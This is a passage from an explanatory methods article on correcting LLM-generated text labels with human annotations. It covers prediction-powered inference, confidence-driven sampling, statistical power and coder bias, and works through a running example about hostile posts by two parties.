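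Both methods also became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. The tests by Egami and colleagues with 100 labels do not contradict this, because estimating one share takes fewer labels than estimating five regression parameters. Researchers can check for problems by reporting the corrected estimate beside the one from human labels alone. Both should be right on average, so a large difference between them, or a larger standard error after correction, is a reason to investigate.

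Researchers can do some of this with existing software. Fang and colleagues list several packages, including ppi_py, which implements prediction-powered inference in Python.

Wang and Li also found an inexpensive way to make corrections more precise. They asked each model for the probability of every permitted label and used these probabilities instead of only the most likely label. This distinguishes a post with a 55% probability of being hostile from one with 98%. The typical error fell by 3 to 21% with simple subtraction and by 0.6 to 4% with the learned prediction. For protest events, even the smaller improvement reduced the number of human labels needed by 7 to 11%, but for hate speech the reduction was close to zero with GPT-5.6 Luna. Without correction, using probabilities was about as likely to make the estimates worse as better.

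### Why human labels alone won one large test

*Large Language Model Hacking*, the study that found wrong conclusions in 31 to 50% of cases, also tested 21 remedies. Baumann and colleagues varied three choices:

- **Which texts people label:** a random sample, the texts on which the model is least confident, or texts chosen by predicted error.
- **How the human labels enter the analysis:** alone, mixed with the model's labels, or as the basis for a statistical correction.
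- **Which model to use, if any:** a random one, GPT-4o, or the one that does best on the human-labelled texts.

With 100 human labels and no model, the false-positive rate was about 10%. This is above the 5% a significance test is supposed to allow, but far below the 30 to 40% from mixing human and model labels without correction. Mixing replaces the model's labels with human ones only for the sampled texts, so the model's errors remain in the rest. In the running example, replacing 200 labels per party would shrink the false gap only from 8 points to about 7.7.

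Correction also controlled false positives, but the share of real differences it missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than with uncorrected mixing. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model worked best, lowering the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%.

Low statistical power explains much of this. Power is the chance that a study detects a difference that exists, and it is low when the standard error is large compared with the difference. Baumann and colleagues counted a difference as real if it was significant when every text in the dataset had a human label, and the datasets often contained thousands of texts. A test based on 100 human labels will miss many of those differences even if the correction works perfectly.

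Suppose 18% of Party A's posts and 22% of Party B's are hostile. With human labels for all 10,000 posts, a researcher would almost always detect this 4-point gap. With 200 human labels per party, the researcher would detect it only about a quarter of the time using the corrected analysis, and about a sixth of the time using the human labels alone.

The uncorrected model labels would put the hostile shares at 20.3% and 31.5%. That gap is highly significant and in the right direction, so it counts as a correct conclusion even though it is nearly three times too large. The same model's labels would also have shown a significant gap if there had been none. Uncorrected labels therefore miss few real differences partly because they produce many false positives, and the 60-point figure makes correction look worse than it is. Baumann and colleagues describe the result as a statistical trade-off rather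 than a failure of the methods.

Statistical power does not explain why 1,000 human labels did better alone than when used to correct model labels. In the other studies, correction usually made estimates at least slightly more precise. Those studies mostly measured how close an estimate came to the truth, while Baumann and colleagues counted "significant" and "not significant" results across many kinds of hypotheses. They also tested small models, whose labels may have added little, and correction methods can be unstable on some data. The results do not show which explanation is right.

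For an applied researcher, the safest reading is that correction cannot replace an adequate number of human labels.

### Sampling where the model is likely to be wrong

Reading a text that the model labelled correctly reveals no error to subtract, so it makes sense to read more of the doubtful ones. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, do this with a method they call confidence-driven inference:

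1. The model labels every text, then gives a probability that each label is correct.
2. People label a first batch. A small program learns from it how the model's errors relate to its stated confidence.
3. The program predicts the squared error for each remaining text. The text's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of that prediction.
4. People label more texts, and the researcher updates the program every 50 or 100 texts.
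5. The researcher divides each correction by the text's chance of selection and sets λ to minimise the error of the final estimate.

The division in the last step prevents the uneven sampling from biasing the result.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on the politeness of online requests, attitudes to global warming and political bias in the media. In all three settings, it reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%, and the model was more accurate when its reported confidence was higher.

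That will not always be so. On the empathy task described earlier, the commercial model Jev was wrong on most of the labels it gave with at least 90% confidence. If people had checked only a small share of those texts, each error they found would have carried a very large weight, and the estimate could have varied widely from sample to sample.

The choice of λ ensures that using the model's labels is no worse than ignoring them in the same unevenly drawn sample, but an ordinary random sample might still have done better. The first batch of human labels should show whether the model's confidence is informative. Researchers can also give every text a minimum chance of selection, as Baumann and colleagues did by mixing in 10% random sampling. In their tests, how they chose texts mattered little compared with how they used the human labels.

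### When the human labels are wrong too

All these methods move the result towards what the human coders would have found if they had labelled the whole collection. If the coders share the model's bias, the correction leaves that bias in place.

In the earlier case, the coders also read blunt posts as hostile, so they agree with two thirds of the model's wrong flags on Party B's posts. With 200 posts per party, Party B's sample appears to contain 8 wrong flags and 4 misses, the same as Party A's. The researcher subtracts 2 points from each party's share and reports 20% for Party A and 28% for Party B, which restores the full false gap of 8 points.

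The result would also look more precise. Because the coders and the model now agree more often, the standard error of the gap falls from 3.2 to 2.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 13 points.

Coders who see the model's labels first can cause a milder version of this problem. If they fix only half of the model's mistakes, the correction removes only half of the false gap.

Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to mistakes in the human labels, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. Researchers who have double-coded the sample can already check for this sensitivity by repeating the correction with each coder's labels separately. If one coder's labels give a gap of zero and another's give 8 points, the finding depends on how people read the codebook, and a larger sample will not remove that dependence.
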